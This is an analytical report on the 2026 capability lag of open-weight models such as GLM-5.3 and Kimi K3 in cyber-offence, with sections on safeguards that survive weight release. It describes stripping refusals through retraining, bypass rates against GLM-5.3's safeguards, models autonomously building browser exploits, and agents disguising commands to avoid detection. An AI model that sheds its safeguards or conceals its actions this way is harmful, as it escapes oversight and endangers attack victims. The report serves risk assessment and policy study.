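Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by giving it and a series of older closed models the same test. They find the earliest closed model with the same score and count the time between the two release dates. If the open-weight model came out in mid-June and the closed model in mid-February, the lag is four months.

An open-weight model's score seldom exactly matches a closed model's, so the lag can be measured in two ways. Suppose the best closed models scored 30% in January, 40% in March and 60% in June, and an open-weight model scores 55% in July. It came out one month after the first closed model to do at least as well, but four months after the last one it beat. Either figure is defensible. The two figures differ most when closed models have recently improved in one big step, as they did in April 2026.

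CAISI combines the results of many tests into a single ability score, using a method similar to one that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d*, the model's odds of solving the task are

10^((*a* − *d*)/400).

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves the task about 91% of the time. The method works even when two models have not taken all the same tests, but the score is less certain with fewer tests.

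Published figures for an open-weight model's lag usually measure it on the day the model was released. If a model arrives four months behind and no better open-weight model follows for two months, the lag grows to six months before it drops again.

### AISI's study of July 2026

UK AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capability in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which covered skills such as exploiting flaws, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years of cybersecurity experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten.

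GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the most cyber-capable closed models four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by six to ten months.

GLM-5.2 kept up with the older closed models at all four difficulty levels, so it did not reach the same average just by doing well on easy tasks. The expert level had only eight tasks, though, so AISI could have missed a moderate difference there.

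AISI also ran both models on its simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete the attack. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the most capable at cyber tasks.

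The lag was longer for a sustained attack than for short tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Its other networks gave broadly similar results, however. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. If planning is the problem, better general training for agents could shorten the lag without extra training in cyber attacks.

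The networks had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up for them. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi considers benchmark scores a ceiling for such models, because nearly everything about them except speed and price tends to be worse than the scores suggest. Both could be right, since AISI was discussing performance on its tests and thezvi was discussing usefulness outside them.

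Finally, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Two Chinese models released that summer provided the first evidence.

### Kimi K3 made partial progress

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested the model together and published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

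One of the tests was ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for up to 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running an attacker's code on the target. Kimi K3 earned 32.2% of the points and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

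Kimi K3's score of 32% came entirely from these partial points, as it never reached the final milestone. The leading US models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

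An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But ten runs are too few to establish the 10% figure, and a real company might notice the failed attempts and respond.

The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models, as CAISI had in its test of GLM-5.2. They call the results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

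### GLM-5.3 nearly matched a model from April

GLM-5.3, launched on 14 August, was a larger advance. On 17 September CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but estimated that it was around four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before the launch was mid-April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

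Anthropic's tests, published on 29 September, point to the same period. GLM-5.3's success rate on ExploitBench was 12%, against 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. On Anthropic's own test, Fasano and colleagues measured success rates of 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos Preview. Kumari reports that this test used 100 randomly selected tasks, and that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of them. GLM-5.3's result therefore shows real progress since GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview both failed at least 94% of the time, so the test can't rank them precisely.

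Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. This is stronger evidence of danger than a benchmark built on published flaws, although one session doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

Anthropic is a competitor and wants mandatory testing, so it benefits if people consider GLM-5.3 dangerous. It has less to gain from telling customers that a cheaper rival nearly equals one of its own models. An estimate from CAISI, a government body, supports the comparison. So does Z.AI's reported ExploitBench score of 54.4%, which is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two may have run the test differently.

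Z.AI's GLM-5.3 can match Mythos Preview and still trail current closed models, because those have improved since April. In the joint test in July, the leading US models took full control in about half of the ExploitBench tasks. Mythos Preview did so in only 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test, although differences in set-up may explain part of that gap.

The type of task also matters. In ExploitBench the model starts with a known flaw and its patch, but in a real intrusion the attacker must choose a route, move between machines and recover from mistakes. Irregular tests these skills with scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios, whereas in separate assessments GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten and another leading closed model completed all 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios were not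 identical, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern in an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which did best on tasks with a clearly defined goal. The assessment also covers multistage attacks and open-ended research on real targets.

High scores at finding flaws may partly reflect memory. Help Net Security reports that when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change by comparison, but this would not help it find a flaw that had always been there. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models. Nobody has measured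 whether this makes open models' lag look longer or shorter.

### Why one model can have several lags

The estimates for each model vary more than the headline figures suggest.

| Open-weight model | What the test covers | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step simulated network | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
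| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | Not named | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | US government cyber assessment | Not named | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | Not named | 6 to 7 months |
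| GLM-5.3 | Multistage attack scenarios | GPT-5.2 | 8 to 9 months |

The eight-month figure for V4-Pro comes from a CAISI evaluation described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The evaluation covers much more than cyber attack, so its result does not contradict AISI's five-month figure.

The 6 to 7 month lag for GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with CAISI's four months, because both figures concern cyber ability. It comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a measurement by the research organisation Epoch AI that ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Epoch's cyber index combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview.

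April's jump may explain much of the disagreement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. A model that falls just short of Mythos Preview is about four and a half months behind when measured from the release of the first closed model to do at least as well, but six to seven months behind when measured from the release of the last leading model it clearly beat, such as Opus 4.6 in February. The two bodies also used different sets of tests, so the jump may not be the whole explanation.

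A test can also be too easy to reveal a lag. On one mathematics benchmark in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. CAISI has not published PortBench, so developers can't train their models on its questions. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

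The lag has not shrunk on every measure. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at three months in October 2025, and its later measurement puts it at four months since January 2026. AISI found that the lag in cyber ability narrowed over roughly the same period. Open-weight developers may therefore have been catching up with closed developers in cyber attack specifically, but not overall.

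The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research rates models by the length of the cyber tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human would need. Lyptus found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models are about 5.7 months behind closed ones. If both figures hold, open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as closed models can. Even with a constant lag, the gap in task length would grow, from 90 minutes when closed models can complete three-hour tasks to six hours when they can complete 12-hour tasks.

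### What open-weight models cost to run

A cheaper model can partly make up for being less capable, because its user can afford longer runs and more attempts. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, AISI estimated the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 versus $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and $0.28 for V4-Pro versus $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. They also leave out the hardest tasks, where a weaker model might need many more attempts.

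When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the usual rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, an increase of that size would take about ten months. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra tokens, a comparison at equal cost would show a shorter lag than AISI's, which gave every model the same number of tokens. But more tokens don't always help. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of the simulated network despite a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

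Open-weight models have not always been cheaper. In CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5-mini matched or beat DeepSeek V3.1 and cost about 35% less on average, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. AISI's comparison is much more favorable to open-weight models, partly because it compares them with Anthropic's large Opus models rather than a small closed model.

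Leading open-weight models are also becoming harder to self-host. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and needs nearly four times as much memory as GLM-5.2. The best open-weight models may therefore improve faster than the ones people can run privately on ordinary equipment.

### More training on the same base model

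Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of text, which takes most of the computing power. They then use *post-training* to improve it at particular kinds of work, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, so a developer can evidently make a model much better at cyber tasks within two months, without a new base model.

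CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all found GLM-5.3 stronger than earlier open-weight models, so the gains are well supported. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI attributes them to training the model in longer and more varied task environments, but the only evidence for this explanation is the company's own statement.

Z.AI also calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Yet Axios reported that Z.AI deliberately had the model practise finding flaws. Both can be true if Z.AI trained the model to find flaws and was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them, where the model card reports the largest gains. The source of the skill matters for forecasts because, if it comes largely from general training in programming, any developer that improves its coding agent may also make it better at hacking, even without intending to.

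### Allegations of copying

US officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American closed models without permission, which means training their own models on the closed models' outputs. This would save time and money because the stronger model has already worked out good answers. Nobody has publicly proved how much distillation contributed to any of the models discussed here.

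In June, Axios covered security evaluations of GLM-5.2 by two companies. One of them, Graphistry, suggested that Z.AI had trained the model on outputs from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to Axios. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls, which would be another explanation for its progress.

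Because Fable 5 was suspended in June, the public could use it for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out. Kratsios could still be right, since a company could collect many outputs in that time and use them late in post-training. But the short period limits how much of Kimi K3's ability could have come from copying Fable 5.

The Decoder argues that copying Claude's answers would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and poorly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for cyber attacks, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect many examples of ordinary programming and few of exploits. This is plausible, but Moonshot would have got the same result if it had put less effort into cyber training.

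The same reasoning makes copying a weaker explanation for GLM-5.3's gains, which were largest on the tasks the classifiers block. Z.AI could have used outputs from older Claude models, whose classifiers blocked less, but its own explanation, that the model practised in task environments, fits the pattern better. If that explanation is true, stricter rules against distillation would do little to slow open-weight models' progress in cyber attack, even if they slowed progress in other areas.

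The White House claimed in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, and describes a cybersecurity test in which GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly copied. One test can't establish a general rule, but a copy may surpass the original because its developer can train it further.

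### The lag in biology is much less certain

No comparable series of measurements appears to exist for biology. The closest substitute is SaferAI's August test, which put GLM-5.2 a few months behind two closed models in both biology and cyber attack. CAISI's biology test is not a substitute because it did not check whether the model's answers were right.

The difference in general science knowledge appears small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On olympiad problems that require more reasoning, the scores were 74.5% and 83.0%. Neither test measures whether a model can help someone carry out a laboratory procedure, which matters more for weapons development than answering exam questions.

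Open-weight models could lag less in biology than in cyberattacks if the danger comes mainly from knowledge, where they have nearly caught up. They could lag more if the danger comes from guiding a project through months of failed experiments, since they did worse on long cyber tasks than on short ones. Developers also can't easily train a model on laboratory work the way Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 on software flaws, because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, while an experiment may take days.

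## Which safeguards survive publication of the weights

Open-weight models gain dangerous abilities within months of closed ones, so it matters a great deal whether a careful developer can publish a capable model that stays safe. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a model that is good at hacking. In biology, researchers have had some success with small models by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training gives little lasting protection in either field, because people who have the weights can undo it.

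### Refusals are easy to remove

An open-weight model keeps its refusals after download if the user leaves it unchanged, and some models refuse more reliably than others. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But it added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, regardless of how resistant the model is to jailbreaks.

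Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars, and the model lost little of its ability, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Others published modified copies within days of the model's release.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but OpenAI got a similar result with its own model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while largely preserving its abilities.

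In Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. According to ITmedia, the 100% figure came from the modified copy of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's customers can't make such a copy of Claude.

Refusal training is fragile because it changes a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that safeguards added late in training do little to change what the model has already learned, so a little further training can make that knowledge available again. Users may even weaken the refusals without noticing, for example when a hospital retrains a model on its own documents to get better summaries.

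Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand such changes. They often report that their safeguards resist hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. (A step is one slight adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of text.) Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

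In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 copies of models modified to remove refusals, and in 2026 it listed over 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Both figures cover only one removal method, so the total is higher. Removing refusals used to take a specialist, but new software has made it much easier.

The count doesn't show how many people misuse these copies. Security researchers have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, and police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Others object to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss. Also, many of the copies are of small models. A modified copy of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, needs as much expensive hardware as the original.

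Making refusals harder to remove gives limited protection, because one person can remove them and share the modified copy. Suppose a new safeguard raises the cost of removing them from $5,000 to $50,000. If one group pays this and 1,000 people download the result, the cost per user is only $50. A safeguard in the weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share a modified copy, not just the average abuser.

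### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different selections of text. They measured the models' knowledge with public questions about viruses, gene editing and similar subjects. The questions are fairly harmless, but someone who could answer them would probably know more dangerous things too.

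To filter the training data, the researchers made a list of technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase and removed 5.0% of that phase's documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

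The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but they did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what the best safeguards added late in training could withstand. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those late safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

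The 300 million tokens of retraining are still only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models originally learned from. The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could do this much could cheaply continue. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The biology, chemistry and cyber test material they took their questions from cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how much of an obstacle this would be.

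Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding another safeguard late in training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and information in the prompt.

This weakness matters for agents because they can search the web for what they don't know. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a paper with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model may add little. Their argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, in which an agent might combine hundreds of papers. Filtering might still hinder an agent with web access, because human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models.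 Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

A developer that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness to its advantage by filtering dangerous biology out of its model and letting only trusted users connect the model to a database with that information.

These experiments may not predict what would happen with a leading model. The largest model had less than a hundredth of GLM-5.3's parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on short questions, not as chatbots or agents. Results were less encouraging for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from its training data and roughly halved several other biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After they removed both models'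 refusals, gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests.

The two results may be compatible. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything potentially relevant, whereas a model trained on half of a dataset still has many chances to learn a fact that appears in several documents. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely publish enough of them for a proper comparison.

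### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. Much of the biology needed for a weapon may fit this description. Filtering works less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, because they don't depend on specific facts. Some models whose developers had filtered out toxic text were easier to manipulate in certain ways than unfiltered ones.

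Someone attacking the hospital in the earlier example needs a model with knowledge of how servers check passwords, how databases answer queries and how programs fail, but a hospital administrator needs the same knowledge to keep the systems running. A developer could leave published exploits and guides to criminal hacking out of the training data, but a model that can read code well may work out an attack without them. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question for filtering.

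Filtering also can't remove skills that a model such as GLM-5.3 gains through practice. A developer could leave out practice at finding flaws, but a model may still get better at hacking as it becomes a better agent. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on hacking challenges, most of its remaining failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches too early. Any developer that wants a good coding agent will try to fix those faults.

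Biology is easier to separate, but filtering it still removes harmless documents, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set their filters to remove too much rather than too little. A vaccine laboratory would find it as hard to teach virology to a model trained on the filtered data as someone trying to make a weapon would. The laboratory could put research papers in the prompt instead, which would be enough for answering questions but perhaps not for harder research.

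### Testing the worst case before publication

A developer that can't make its safeguards last can still find out how dangerous its model would be without them. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Most developers instead test the model they plan to release, including its refusals.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over $1 million, who could retrain the model but not build an equally good one from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with already available open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields.

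In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It did slightly better overall than existing open-weight models, though on most tests at least one of those models came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. In hacking, it never beat o3, and neither model could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that publication would add little risk, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

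OpenAI didn't retrain the other open-weight models in its comparison, so it probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how far its own was ahead. But an attacker with better tools or more training data might have got more out of gpt-oss-120b than OpenAI did. Repeated attempts could also help, since Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live system might attract attention.

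A year later, the same two comparisons could lead to opposite conclusions. By July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a full simulated network attack, although not on one of the networks OpenAI had used. A new open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3 would probably be much better at hacking than o3, so OpenAI's first comparison would no longer be reassuring. The new model could still pass the second comparison, because it would add little to what people can already download.

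Wallace and colleagues foresaw this problem and advised developers to also consider absolute risk, since small increases can add up. They also predicted that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods. A developer can use their test to find out that a model is too dangerous to publish, but not to make it safer.

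Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten popular open-weight language models from 2025, one from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately modified version of its model. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, usually briefly, and none mentioned training the model to resist modification. Z.AI mentioned none of the review's five types of safeguard for GLM-4.5. Developers may have taken precautions that they didn't describe, but outsiders can't check those.

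### What researchers still can't do

Casper and colleagues, who include four researchers from UK AISI, list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. One is whether resistance to retraining can ever become a serious obstacle. They note that even when a model withstands thousands of retraining steps, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Researchers also lack a standard set of attacks for testing, so a safeguard that looks strong in one paper may fail against a different attack in another.

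Filtering training data may become harder as models improve. A larger model might learn a dangerous fact from fewer mentions, or work it out from harmless material that a filter would leave in. Filters also have to work in many languages. The developer may discover a gap only after a long and expensive training run, and might then have to start again.

Some proposals avoid giving users the complete model. A developer could publish most of the weights and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without the developer. This would preserve some control, but it would slow the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that the model works only on inputs the developer has processed, but current methods can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters. Casper and colleagues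 regard these proposals as possible steps before full publication, not as permanent safeguards for open weights.

Developers also have weak commercial incentives to build more durable safeguards. They pay for the work, but much of the benefit goes to other people, and customers may prefer a rival's model that is easier to adapt. Even so, Casper and colleagues think that combining several imperfect methods could substantially reduce the risk.

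### What Z.AI's precautions achieved

Z.AI took more precautions with GLM-5.3 than it had documented for the earlier GLM-4.5. Baptista and Chen report that the company delayed the weights, gave security partners early access, set up systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. According to Axios, Z.AI also offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for flaws if their maintainers wanted it to.

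| Precaution | Before Z.AI published the weights | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week delay | Z.AI could test the model and still cancel the release | Z.AI can't recall the copies |
| Early access for security partners | Partners could look for flaws before attackers had the model | Any fixes still protect the people who install them |
| Screening and monitoring | Z.AI could check all use of its own service | Self-hosted copies escape both |
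| Added refusals | The model could decline malicious requests | They last until someone removes them |
| Scans for open-source maintainers | Maintainers could learn of flaws early | Z.AI can continue the scans, and fixes remain useful |

Early access and the scans are the most durable of these precautions, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. But two weeks is a short time for repairs, and Z.AI said its models had found more than 1,000 flaws of critical or high severity.

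Z.AI could also have used the delay to inform its decision to publish. It could have made a modified copy of the model, as Anthropic later did, and tested what an attacker could do with it. Casper and colleagues describe a related option, in which a developer lets users retrain a model through its own service before publishing the weights, so that it can see what they try to turn the model into. Such tests are most useful if the developer is prepared to cancel the release when the results are bad.

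Anthropic's experiment showed that the added refusals were the weakest precaution once the weights were published. They may still stop a casual user who doesn't look for a modified copy. Z.AI acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the published model.

The two-week delay also didn't cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. Z.AI published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the main model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Flash has 320 billion parameters, so it needs less than half as much memory as the main model and is easier to self-host. In Anthropic's $20 test, Flash later combined two known flaws into a working exploit.

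## Whether wider access has led to more harm

Anyone can now download a model that writes working exploits, in a version that won't refuse. This doesn't necessarily lead to more damage, because an attacker has to do much more than write an exploit. Many serious security flaws became public in October 2026 and attackers used several of them, but the published investigations don't trace those attacks to an open-weight model. Investigators could easily miss such a link, because self-hosted models leave little evidence that outsiders can find.

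### From a working exploit to a victim

According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an attacker must not only build an exploit but also find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection. An attacker who gets in must then use the access, for example by copying data, demanding a ransom or selling the access to someone else.

Building the exploit used to take the longest. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 flaws and found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of 18 recently patched Firefox flaws in about 12 hours. It built the first within an hour of the fix becoming public, while Firefox users had to wait 18 days for the fixed version of the browser.

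Agents can also search for targets. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude examined the networks of about 30 organisations while people made a few main decisions. Tests rarely cover whether agents can choose a target, because the testers supply one.

An attacker can send an exploit for a server flaw straight to the server over the internet, but an exploit for a browser flaw works only if somebody opens a malicious page. A model can write the email that links to the page, but the recipient still has to click the link.

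Agents' ability to avoid detection is harder to assess. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results don't show whether an agent could stay hidden. The agents that broke into Hugging Face disguised many of their commands. The company still detected them, but only after they had taken credentials.

There is better evidence on what agents do once they are inside a target's systems. In the three simulated attacks that GLM-5.3 completed for Irregular, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired the programs it needed to extract the data. Irregular used the version that Z.AI had officially released, and Help Net Security reports that it refused none of the tasks, so an attacker might not need a modified copy for this work.

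Those simulations end when the model obtains the data, but a criminal still has to turn it into money. Saxe describes an economy of access brokers, payment channels and markets for attack tools, and argues that no single task limits most of this economy.

Suppose a gang can build two exploits a month, deliver ten, and make money from five break-ins. It completes two attacks a month, because building exploits is its slowest step. If a model lets it build 40 exploits, 20 times as many, its attacks rise only two and a half times, to five, because it can't make money from more than five break-ins. If agents also double what it can do at the other two steps, it completes ten. These invented numbers assume one victim per exploit, but an exploit for a widely used program can work on thousands, so a single good one may matter far more than the example suggests.

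### Epoch AI's Firefox test

In autumn 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The model took 12 to 48 hours for each release. Epoch reported the flaw to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000.

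Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* puts the computing cost of individual trials at about $1,000. It cautions that the result doesn't mean any user could repeat the attack, because the researchers had prepared the environment and set the conditions in advance.

Nobody lost any files in the test. Lambert uses it to illustrate how many conditions an attack depends on, since the attacker would still need to plant the page somewhere and wait for Firefox users to visit. That is a fair description of the remaining work, but some criminals have already done it. A gang that runs fraudulent websites has a steady supply of visitors but may lack a browser exploit.

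The result also tempers Mozilla's optimism. After the company had fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla reasoned that attackers lose their advantage once machines can find every flaw that a skilled human can. That may be right in the long run, but in the autumn a model that anyone could download still breached six releases in a row.

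### Lambert's first forecast

In April, Nathan Lambert treated Mythos as a harder case than earlier scares about open models. He wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the dangers people had feared from GPT-4, especially in biology, were mostly hypothetical, while the problem in cybersecurity was clear and present.

More than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, he argued that the model had by all measures reached the level at which Mythos had alarmed people, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have been an acceleration of existing trouble.

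Lambert also said that people who warned about open weights had in effect predicted that current open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure on an unprecedented scale. He said this prediction could be tested, and he thought the evidence would prove it wrong.

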